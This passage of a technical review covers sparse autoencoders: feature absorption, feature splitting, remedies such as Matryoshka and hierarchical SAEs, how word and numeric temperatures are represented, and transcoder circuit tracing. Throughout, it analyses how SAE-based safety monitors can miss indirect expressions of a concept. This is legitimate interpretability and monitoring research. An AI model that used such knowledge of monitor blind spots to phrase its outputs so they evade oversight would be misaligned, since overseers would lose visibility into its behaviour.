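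Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for the L1 penalty, which adds up the feature activations. They use a number δ that runs from 0 (the ideal solution) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder rows are u − δw and w, and the decoder directions are u and w + δu. On "short", the first feature has an activation of (u − δw) · (u + w) = 1 − δ and the second has an activation of 1. The decoder then gives

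(1 − δ)u + (w + δu) = u + w

which is exact for every δ. The activations add up to 2 − δ on "short" and to 1 on other words with S. With the rates above, the average penalty is 0.01(2 − δ) + 0.09 = 0.11 − 0.01δ, so each step towards full absorption lowers the loss.

The proof compares solutions only within this family, so it doesn't show that training must end at δ = 1. It also lets the decoder direction of "short" grow longer, since w + u has a length of about 1.41. If the SAE keeps all its directions at length 1, as the one built by Bricken and colleagues did, the "short" feature has to fire at 1.41 to compensate. The activations on "short" then add up to 1.41 instead of 2, a smaller reduction than in the proof.

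The same saving is available for every word with S that has a feature of its own:

| Absorbed words, as a share of all tokens | Active features, ideal | Active features, absorbed | Recall of "starts with S" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% ("short" alone) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 9% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10% (all of them) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0% |

The general feature has perfect precision in the first three rows, even when it misses nine out of ten words. In the last row it is gone, and only the narrow features represent the first letter.

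### Absorption in a toy model

To check that training finds such solutions, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four known concepts, each with its own direction, and trained an SAE with four features on 100 million of them. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second concept occur only with the first. The first concept's feature stayed off whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a mixture of both concepts. The SAE still recovered the other two concepts cleanly.

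Real concepts vary in strength and rarely occur together without exception, so they also tested versions that allowed for each of these. When the strength of the broad concept varied, its feature often fired weakly instead of switching off. The feature's activation was 1.00 when the broad concept occurred alone at full strength, but only 0.22 when the narrow concept was also present, and 0 when the broad concept's strength dropped to 0.75. When the narrow concept occurred with the broad one 95% of the time, the broad concept's feature fell from 1.00 to 0.67. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the broad concept in all of these cases except when it occurs alone.

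A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, even though it has no sparsity penalty. When one feature switches off, another can be active in its place and improve the reconstruction.

### The first-letter experiment

Spelling is a convenient test for a real model because the right answer is never in doubt. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's. They did this for all the SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features that Google DeepMind had released for the model's main activations.

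No SAE matched the probes on F1 score, which combines precision and recall. SAEs with few active features per token tended to have first-letter features with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many tended to have the reverse. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they were trained for this task, but it shows that the activation contained the first letter on many tokens where the feature missed it.

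The "starts with S" feature had an F1 score of 0.81, but on the word "short", a separate "short" feature substituted for it. The "short" feature's direction aligned with the probe's only about a fifth as well as the "starts with S" feature's did. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much first-letter information as the "starts with S" feature does on other words.

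To check whether the model uses this contribution, they set one feature at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" feature lowered this relative score by more than 6 points, while removing any other feature lowered it by well under 0.5. After they took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of that feature had little effect.

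### How often it happens

One word could be an oddity, so Chanin and colleagues turned the case into a metric:

1. For each letter, find the main features. Start with a sparse probe on one feature and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which the linear probe is right and all the main features are off.
3. On each of these words, estimate how much every active feature affects the model's answer.
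4. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words on which the probe is right.

If the probe is right on 1,000 words that start with S, the main features miss 150 of them, and 100 of those pass step 4, the absorption rate is 10%. The other 50 would be misses of another kind.

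They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number of L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token, and it varied a lot between letters.

The metric probably understates the problem. It detects substitution by a single feature, but ignores cases where the main feature fires weakly rather than not at all, and cases where several features represent the first letter together, so it would miss almost all dispersal. Chanin and colleagues describe a looser version in an appendix that would add up the contributions of several features along the probe's direction, but they did not use it for their results. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first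 letter to the position where it will answer, and removing a feature on the original word changes nothing.

### Splitting leaves fewer surprises

Absorption is a special case of feature splitting, the division of a broad feature into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary of 1 million features, two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million. A monitor that moved from the smallest dictionary to the largest and still used only one San Francisco feature would probably miss much of what it used to catch.

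All eleven features are recognisably about San Francisco, so someone who reads the labels could find and monitor them all. The same is true of two features that Chanin and colleagues found for the letter L, one for "l" and one for "L". A sparse probe that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than a probe that used one, and adding a third feature barely improved the score.

Absorption is harder to repair by hand. Someone looking for features about the letter S would be unlikely to add one labelled "short", and the general feature still looks intact. Adding every feature that has absorbed part of the concept would also bring in whatever else those features respond to.

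A concept can also be spread over several features because it is too rare to have its own. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories, such as chemical elements and foods, and checked which ones had their own feature. A concept's chance of having one passed 50% when its frequency in the training text was roughly 1 divided by the number of working features. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a 50% chance would therefore require about a billion working features. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, and they could find features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. An SAE can still represent a concept that lacks its own feature through a combination of others. In their example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

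This suggests that a general feature may miss very common terms more often than very rare ones. A very common term is likely to have its own feature, which could absorb it, while a very rare term has no such feature, so the general feature would have to cover it. A monitor for poisons might then miss "arsenic" but catch an obscure toxin. This is a rough guess that no one seems to have tested.

### From spelling to meaning

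The proof needs only a narrow concept that comes with a broad one, so it applies to meanings as well as spelling. Many meanings are related this way. For example, arsenic is a poison, and boiling water is hot. It is still uncertain how often absorption happens with meanings in practice.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate feature for that name fired instead. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe a general feature for ratings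 and rankings that seems not to fire in some cases because a feature for university rankings fires instead.

The most systematic evidence comes from images. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained six kinds of SAE on the activations of three image encoders. They linked a narrow feature to a broad one if the broad one was usually active when the narrow one was, using 500,000 images, and tested the links on another 500,000. Many of the resulting hierarchies made sense. One had a feature for birds at the top, a feature for chickens below it, and features for roosters, hens and eggs below that. (It also counted angels as birds, presumably because of the wings.)

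However, the strengths of linked features often didn't match. Stronger evidence of a hen in an image should usually mean stronger evidence of a bird. In a standard TopK SAE, the two features' strengths were poorly correlated, and the broad feature was often weaker than the narrow one. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as distinct from hard absorption, in which the broad feature is off. Soft absorption resembles the weak firing in the toy model and would cause the same problem for a monitor with a fixed threshold.

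We can't tell from their study how common hard absorption is, though, because a broad feature that was usually off when the narrow one was on would not have been linked to it. The comparison therefore left out the worst cases. Some mismatches are also reasonable, since an encoder may have stronger evidence that an image contains an egg than that a chicken laid it. The findings make it likely that absorption affects meanings as well as spelling, but there is still no rate for meanings in text to compare with the first-letter results.

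Even a high rate of absorption would explain only some of the misses that matter for indirect expression. Because of absorption, a monitor that relies on a heat feature may miss "boiling", "scalding" and "molten", since each word entails heat and is common enough to have its own feature. But these words express heat fairly directly, and a keyword list would catch them.

The proof does not predict this for "The water is like lava". The word "lava" may have a feature that has absorbed heat, but then the heat feature would also fail to activate in a geology textbook, so the simile would not be the cause. The sentence about the cook waiting for the lid to rattle fits the proof's conditions even less. Lids and cooks often appear without anything hot, so training for sparsity does not favor a narrow feature that absorbs the concept of heat. If the monitor misses that sentence, the cause is probably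 something else, such as a raw score just below the cutoff or the model's failure to infer that the water is hot.

### SAEs that protect general features

The most widely tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls. It orders the features and defines several nested dictionaries, for instance the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all of them:

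L = ‖x − x̂_1000‖² + ‖x − x̂_4000‖² + ‖x − x̂_16000‖²

Each x̂ uses only the features in its own dictionary. (The sizes are invented, and the full loss has a further term that keeps features from dying out.)

The S example shows why this helps. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in the largest. If the "starts with S" feature stays off on "short", the two smaller dictionaries can't rebuild any of u + w, and each has a squared error of 2. If the feature fires, only w is missing and each error is 1. With "short" at 1% of tokens, absorption adds 0.01 to each smaller dictionary's average error, or 0.02 in total, while saving 0.01λ in an SAE with a sparsity penalty. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if λ is greater than 2. By the same reasoning, the method should offer little protection when both features are in the smallest dictionary.

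In a toy model similar to the one above, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true concepts and kept the broad features on. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard SAEs and gave better results with sparse probes, but had slightly worse reconstruction and took modestly longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites similar results from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but notes that nothing guarantees that two training runs will find the same useful features.

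Grandien and colleagues found that, on images, Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAE features also lost sensitivity in wider dictionaries, so absorption may not be the main reason for that decline.

Muchane and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level of general features, each with its own set of 16 or 64 narrower ones. A narrow feature can be active only if its parent is, so it can't replace its parent. In one example, a top-level feature for marriage has narrower features for divorce and engagement. On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with little extra compute. Absorption on the first-letter task was also lower and rose more slowly with width. Some absorption remained, probably because one top-level feature can still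 absorb another.

To measure substitution across languages, they also translated 1,000 English sentences into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for a standard SAE. This is an improvement, but more than half of the strongest features still changed with the language.

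It is disputed whether the hierarchy is meaningful. When Grandien and colleagues trained the same design on images, the narrow features were often no more specific than their parents, or had no clear meaning. The marriage example comes from text and was picked to illustrate the idea, so both findings could be right. For monitoring, it is safer to conclude only that a parent feature in such an SAE will be on whenever its children are. Someone still has to check what the children respond to.

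### No single correct list of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use two experiments, mostly on GPT-2, to argue that no dictionary size gives one feature for each concept the model uses.

In the first, the researchers inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE lacked information that they captured. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller SAE. The other features mostly duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and they made the reconstruction worse unless the researchers removed the overlapping features from the smaller SAE.

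In the second experiment, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features and found that many of these directions break down into simpler parts. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts including science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the experiments covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

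Sparsity can explain why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, so only one has to fire. This is sparser, but "blue" no longer has its own feature. A monitor for blue would then need three features instead of one, and if it watched only "blue square", it would miss every blue circle.

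The model's activation is the same in both cases, so how far a concept spreads depends on the dictionary as well as the text. Feature counts from different SAEs therefore can't be compared directly. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. For a monitor, a narrow dictionary is more likely to have an intact general feature, but also more likely to have no feature for a rare concept.

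## "Boiling water" and "100 °C": equivalent descriptions with no strong feature in common

When absorption turns a feature off, the model's activation still contains the general concept in its usual direction, so a linear probe can find it. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" pose a harder problem, because a model may represent heat in different directions depending on whether words or numbers express it. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studies how models relate the two phrases. The paper is mainly about how a model arranges its representations, but it also checks which SAE features the phrases share.

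### Comparing words with numbers

Most of the work used Gemma-2-2b-it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Cowley and colleagues made one vector for each of 18 water words, which ranged from "ice" to "steam" and from "icy water" to "boiling water". They made another for every whole degree from −20 to 110 °C, and did the same in Fahrenheit. Each vector took three steps:

1. They started with 72 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a bakery as it opens in the morning.
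2. A language model wrote two replies to each prompt, one with the concept and one without. For "snow", the first reply had snowflakes falling outside the bakery, and the second didn't mention water in any form.
3. They computed a concept direction from the two sets of replies, using Gemma's average activation over all their tokens.

The numeric prompts asked what an instrument showed. Replies with the concept followed fixed patterns such as "The reading comes to 100 °C", and replies without it gave no figure. The numeric texts contained no water words and the water texts contained no numeric temperatures, so any similarity had to come from the model rather than from texts that mentioned both.

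To check the vectors, the researchers added each one to the model's activations as it wrote and had another model judge whether the concept turned up in fluent, relevant text. On a scale from 0 to 2, the vectors for water words averaged between 1.09 and 1.70, depending on the layer, but those for Celsius temperatures averaged only between 0.19 and 0.50, so the numeric vectors are rough. This probably doesn't undermine the main result, which stayed significant at layer 10 after the researchers dropped the 30% of word–temperature pairs with the weakest vectors.

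### Arranged alike without a shared direction

The comparison used differences between vectors. Subtracting the vector for "icy water" from the one for "boiling water" cancels whatever the two have in common, such as being about water. The matching numerical difference is the vector for "100 °C" minus the one for "1 °C". Cowley and colleagues gave every water word a nominal temperature, such as 8 °C for cold water and 55 °C for hot water, which produced 49 pairs of matching differences.

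A small example with invented numbers shows how the changes can form the same pattern while pointing in different directions. Suppose an activation has four entries:

| Phrase | Vector | Temperature | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy water | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 °C | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Warm water | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 35 °C | (0, 0, 1, 3) |
| Boiling water | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 100 °C | (0, 0, 2, 4) |

The change from icy to warm water is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the change from 1 to 35 °C is (0, 0, 0, 2). These are at right angles, and so are the other matching changes. But comparing the changes within each column gives the same cosine similarities (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle):

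| Two changes | Water | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Icy to warm, warm to boiling | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Icy to warm, icy to boiling | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Warm to boiling, icy to boiling | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The water phrases and the temperatures have the same shape, like a drawing and a copy of it on another sheet of paper.

The same pattern appears in Gemma, but with much more noise. The 49 changes form 1,176 pairs. Cowley and colleagues ranked these pairs by similarity, once for the water words and once for the numbers, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's ρ). At layer 10 of 26, the correlation was 0.62. When they assigned the temperatures to the words at random, it averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 in only 5% of the assignments. The random average is well above zero because two changes that both start from "ice", for example, are similar however the temperatures are assigned.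 The average cosine similarity between a change in words and the matching change in numbers was only 0.07.

The result was almost the same in Fahrenheit, and it held at all nine layers tested and in two models with 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen3. Even the water words had no single "warmer" direction. The average cosine similarity between two of their changes was 0.16, compared with 0.24 for Celsius, which is far less tidy than the invented example.

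Cowley and colleagues suspect that the matching arrangement lets a model compare the two domains with little computation. They note that they measured only a correlation, and that showing the model uses this arrangement would require tracing its internal computation.

### Which SAE features the phrases share

They next ran the same texts through an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 10, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. For each concept they averaged every feature's activation over the tokens, subtracted the average for the texts without the concept, and kept the 20 features with the largest differences. "Boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their 20 features, and "steam" and 105 °C also shared none.

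Most of the other words did share a feature with their temperature, but it was very general. Five words for frozen water (ice, hail, snow, frost and sleet) shared one labelled "seasonal weather and winter apparel". Of the seven phrases with an adjective, such as "cold water", all except "boiling water" shared one labelled "temperature variations and measurements".

The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.016 for matching pairs and 0.012 for mismatched pairs. Two lists of 20 features that share one feature have an overlap of 1/39, or 0.026, so the average for matching pairs would be 0.016 if those 11 words each shared one feature and the other seven shared none. Since mismatched pairs overlapped almost as much, the shared features seem to indicate that a text is about temperature or winter, but not how hot or cold anything is.

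This looks like substitution, but the method could also have hidden a shared heat feature, partly because it averages activations over tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heat feature has an activation of 40 on "boiling" and zero on the other 79 tokens of a scene. Its average is 0.5, so it ranks below a general water feature that averages 2 over the scene and is off in the texts without water. A monitor that uses the highest activation in the text would score the heat feature at 40. Averaging would dilute the feature much less in a one-line thermometer reading, so it could be in the top 20 for "100 °C" but not for "boiling water". A shared feature could also rank just below the top 20 for both.

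The two kinds of text were also very different, with the water words in descriptive scenes of a few sentences and the temperatures in short instrument reports. Features for kitchens or measuring devices should mostly cancel out, because the comparison texts without the concept had similar settings, but some of the strongest features may still represent steam in one case and numbers or units in the other. It would help to know how much the features for "boiling water" overlap with those for "hot water", and those for 100 °C with those for 212 °F. If even those overlaps were small, the lack of a shared strong feature between "boiling water" and 100 °C would be less surprising.

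The size of the dictionary may also affect how much the two descriptions have in common. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of features that fire together in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. In a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 features, one group fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One feature in the group is always active, while others represent "some of" and "all of". "Many of" activates the "some of" feature more strongly, and "almost all of" activates the "all of" feature more strongly. These groups were smaller and rarer in wider dictionaries. A wider dictionary might therefore give "boiling water" and "100 °C" even less in common, although it might also include a feature for very hot things that the smaller one lacks.

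### Could absorption explain the missing feature?

If the model had a direction for "very hot", an SAE could absorb it into one narrow feature for "boiling water" and another for "100 °C". The two phrases would then have no feature in common, even though the activations for both contained the "very hot" direction.

We can work out what this would look like. Let u be "very hot" and c be "very cold", and suppose that each phrase adds a direction of its own:

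- icy water = c + w₁, and boiling water = u + w₂
- 1 °C = c + n₁, and 100 °C = u + n₂

The matching changes are (u − c) + (w₂ − w₁) and (u − c) + (n₂ − n₁). If all six directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the common part u − c accounts for half of the squared length of each change, so the cosine similarity between the changes is 0.5. Absorption in the SAE doesn't alter the model's activations, so the similarity would still be 0.5 however much absorption occurred. The measured average of 0.07 suggests that the common part accounts for only about 7% of the squared length.

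Absorption alone probably can't explain the result, because the activations contain little of a shared heat direction for the SAE to absorb. But the average similarity covers all 49 changes, including small ones such as dew to a puddle, and the similarity for icy to boiling water could be higher.

The subtraction would also cancel a direction for "this is about temperature" if every phrase had it. The feature for temperature variations and measurements may represent such a direction, and absorption is more plausible here. "Boiling water" is a common phrase that may well have its own feature, which could have fired in place of the general one. That would explain why, of the phrases with an adjective, only "boiling water" lacked the general feature. One test is whether the strongest features for "boiling water" point partly in the general feature's direction. Alternatively, the general feature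 might have ranked below 20th.

### What this implies for a monitor

A linear probe avoids the problems caused by SAE thresholds and absorption, but it may still miss numeric temperatures if it is trained only on water words. In the invented example, such a probe could learn the weights (1, 1, 0, 0). It would give 2 for icy water, 4 for warm water and 6 for boiling water, but 0 for every numeric temperature. A probe trained on both kinds of description could learn (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives 2, 4 and 6 in both columns. A threshold of 5 would then catch both "boiling water" and 100 °C.

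Suppose a probe in Gemma points along the change in activation from icy to boiling water, and its reading rises by 10 over that change. The change from 1 °C to 100 °C has a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the first, so if both changes were equally long, the reading would rise by about 0.7. A monitor trained on one form could therefore miss the other, even if it uses the whole activation. Training it on examples of both forms would address this.

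This is a prediction from the geometry, since Cowley and colleagues didn't test a monitor. They suggest that such arrangements could help safety monitoring because they exist even when no context calls for the comparison. But their method requires someone to specify in advance which concepts correspond, so it can't by itself find an expression that nobody thought of.

There are also reasons to expect a real monitor to do better than this. The two phrases are not synonymous. 100 °C could be the temperature of a sauna, so a monitor for boiling water should not flag that phrase on its own. A sentence such as "The pot holds water at 100 °C" also mentions water, so it would probably activate some of the same features as "boiling water". The model might also infer from that sentence that the water is boiling, whereas a temperature reading alone gives little basis for that inference. Finally, the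 comparison of SAE features covers only one layer of one small model, and the results from larger models confirm only the arrangement.

### The same test on metaphors

Cowley and colleagues applied their method to three metaphors that are common in English:

| Metaphor | Example of a pair | Pairs | Average cosine similarity of matching changes in Gemma | Layers with significant agreement, out of four |
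|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGUMENT IS WAR | attack, criticise | 11 | 0.07 to 0.14 | Gemma 4, OLMo 4, Qwen 4 |
| IMPORTANCE IS SIZE | tiny, negligible | 9 | 0.18 to 0.25 | Gemma 4, OLMo 4, Qwen 4 |
| IDEAS ARE FOOD | digest, comprehend | 12 | 0.10 to 0.14 | Gemma 4, OLMo 2, Qwen 3 |

The texts used each word only literally, so "attack" meant an armed assault, and phrases such as "a half-baked idea" did not appear. Even so, the words for war and argument were arranged alike. As with temperature, the matching changes pointed in quite different directions, although they were slightly more similar than chance would predict.

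The evidence for IDEAS ARE FOOD is weak. At layer 10 of Gemma, the result stopped being significant once Cowley and colleagues removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors hadn't worked. A fourth test compared professions role by role, for example doctor, patient and clinic with lawyer, client and law firm. Only two of the ten pairs of professions showed significant agreement. They think this may be because the professions were already very similar, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the roles. The test also had little statistical power because it used only six roles per profession.

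They reported SAE features only for water and temperature, so we don't know whether "attack" and "criticise" share any. The texts were also literal, so we can't tell from the results which features would fire on "She attacked his argument" or "The water is like lava".

### Temperatures as points on a curve

A further question is how an SAE represents a concept that can take many values, such as temperature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 150 sentences like "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The model's activations formed a smooth path on which similar temperatures were close together. Activations for days of the week formed a loop, and those for colours formed a curved surface. The paper calls such shapes *manifolds*.

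Moving an activation along the temperature path smoothly shifted the model's probabilities for the word after ", which is" across a range from "freezing" to "burning". The model can therefore turn a number into a word for heat, even if it represents the two differently at the layer being studied. A monitor that reads the activations after this step might catch both descriptions.

Suppose the temperatures lie on a quarter of a circle. An SAE could represent them with two features, A and B, whose directions span the whole curve, or with separate features for individual temperatures:

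| Temperature | Position | A, B | "0 °C", "50 °C", "100 °C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 50 °C | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 100 °C | (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution *capture* and the second *tiling*. Both reconstruct these three positions exactly. But at 50 °C, capture uses two active features with a total activation of 1.41, while tiling uses one with an activation of 1. A penalty on either quantity therefore favours tiling, much as it favours absorption. However, tiling needs more features to cover the temperatures in between.

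Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five types on Llama, with about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and kept those that reconstructed the activations well. Every type needed far more features for a manifold than the number of dimensions it occupied, often about ten times as many. Several overlapping features were active at each point, and the set changed gradually along the curve. They call this *dilution*. For a monitor, it combines dispersal, since each value is spread across several features, with substitution, since distant values activate different features.

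Most of the SAEs had some features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that represented the decade. A monitor that used a single last-digit feature to detect 1984 would also flag 1974 and 1994.

The number of features an SAE can activate at once also matters. In a test with 48 artificial manifolds, TopK SAEs came closest to capturing them when that number was about four. When it was lower, unrelated manifolds shared features, and when it was higher, each manifold had redundant features. The best number is presumably different in a real model and might vary by concept.

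*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why the type of SAE also matters. A JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If temperatures lay on a straight line, it could fire above 80 °C or below 0 °C, but not only between 20 and 25 °C. If they lay on a curve, it could fire only in that range, because a flat boundary can cut off a short section of a curve. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each input, so a feature can be active only within a narrow range where it outranks others, but the fixed number suits some concepts better than others. Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs miss concepts that don't fit the assumptions built into their design. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so other types of SAE might give a different overlap between "boiling water" and "100 °C".

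If the features for one concept are scattered, a monitor could watch the whole group, but someone has to find the group first. Comparing feature directions may miss it, because features on the same curve don't necessarily point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies and their links to other features would predict. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labelled examples. They describe the approach as a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

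### Features with several directions

The alternative is to build the groups into the SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, first analyse why ordinary SAEs split a concept with several dimensions. Suppose that a concept can point in any direction within a space of d dimensions, that its vectors have length t, and that only one feature may be active at a time. To keep the reconstruction error below ε everywhere, the number of features must grow at least in proportion to

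(t/ε)^(d − 1)

Halving the allowed error therefore at least doubles the number of features in two dimensions and quadruples it in three.

They also prove that an L1 penalty can push an SAE towards such a solution. If the SAE has one feature for each dimension and one spare feature, turning the spare feature towards a diagonal direction lowers the loss. In the temperature example, this corresponds to adding the "50 °C" feature to A and B.

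This partly explains the splitting that Bhalla and colleagues observed. The proof assumes an L1 penalty, which only one of their five SAE types used. It also points towards a solution with one active feature for each value, but they found several.

Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE in which each unit is a group of several directions. The SAE keeps only the groups with the strongest overall activation. An active group counts once toward the sparsity limit, however many of its directions are used, so there is no longer a reason to tile. In GPT-2, one group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons. Earlier work on standard SAEs had found 35 separate features for days, months and years.

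The groups also reduced absorption on the first-letter task. Dalili and Mahdavi's SAE had an average absorption score of 0.046, compared with 0.114 for a standard TopK SAE trained on the same GPT-2 data, though their SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse. The reduction was smaller on Mistral-7B, a larger model, where their SAE had an absorption rate of 18.3%, compared with 24.0% for a standard SAE trained on twice as much data.

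A monitor could watch one of these groups instead of dozens of features, but it couldn't just raise a flag whenever the group is active. A temperature group would respond to 1 °C as well as 100 °C, so the monitor would also have to read the position within the group. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a group doesn't show how the different values are arranged in it, and they worked this out partly by manual inspection.

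Such a group also might not include both words and numbers. It could contain all the numeric temperatures, but Gemma's activations for the water words change in directions almost unrelated to those for the numbers, so the SAE might well put the words in a second group. A monitor for dangerously hot water would then have to combine both groups, and would need examples of both words and numbers to learn which positions in each group mean "hot".

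## Concepts a text implies but never names: Texas and the secret word

A language model often has to work out something a text leaves unsaid in order to continue it. If the usual features for the unsaid concept activate, a monitor could catch an indirect expression whose wording nobody had planned for. Researchers have seen such features activate for concepts the text never names. How often this happens seems to depend on the layer, the token and what the model is about to write.

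### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial Anthropic model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or inferred that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital.

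To find out, the researchers traced the features that led to the answer. These features came from a *transcoder*, which differs from an SAE in what it tries to predict. An SAE reads an activation x and rebuilds the same x. A transcoder reads the input to one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, and predicts the layer's output:

- SAE error: ‖x − x̂‖²
- Transcoder error: ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

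A transcoder can therefore replace the layers it imitates. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, introduces a cross-layer version, in which a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

SAE features describe parts of an activation, while transcoder features describe parts of an MLP layer's computation. If a transcoder has an active Texas feature, later activations probably contain information about Texas. But an SAE trained on those activations might divide that information differently or miss it, so the Texas result may not apply to SAEs.

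Lindsey and colleagues used the transcoder to build an *attribution graph*, a map of how the active features influence each other and the answer:

1. They ran the prompt through a copy of the model with transcoder features in place of the MLP neurons. The copy used the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and an error term for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
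2. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
3. They removed the features and connections that contributed little.
4. They looked at texts that activate the remaining features and grouped by hand those with related meanings and similar roles.

In the resulting graph, the "Dallas" features, and to a lesser extent the "state" features, activated a group of Texas features. The "capital" features activated a group that favours naming a capital city. Together, the two groups raised the probability of "Austin". The model also used a shortcut alongside this two-step route, with "Dallas" connecting directly to features that favour saying "Austin".

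The graph describes the copy, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features, and the most likely answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the features for another place, which they had found with a similar prompt. The new answers in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* were the capitals of the substituted places:

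| Features put in place of Texas | City in the similar prompt | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

This is strong evidence that the model represents Texas and uses it to answer. The places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, possibly because their features fit less naturally into a prompt about a state.

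### Several features for one state

The "Texas" in the graph was a group of features. Lindsey and colleagues found several features for different contexts related to the state, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. Each feature represented something narrower than Texas, and only the group as a whole represented the state.

Concepts that the prompt named also had several features. The "capital" group included four features that fire most strongly on the exact word "capital", and others that respond to the idea in several languages. The absence of the word "Texas" from the prompt therefore can't explain the number of Texas features.

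The experiment doesn't show whether any one Texas feature fires on most prompts that imply the state. A prompt about the Alamo might activate a different subset of them, and the interventions changed the whole group at once.

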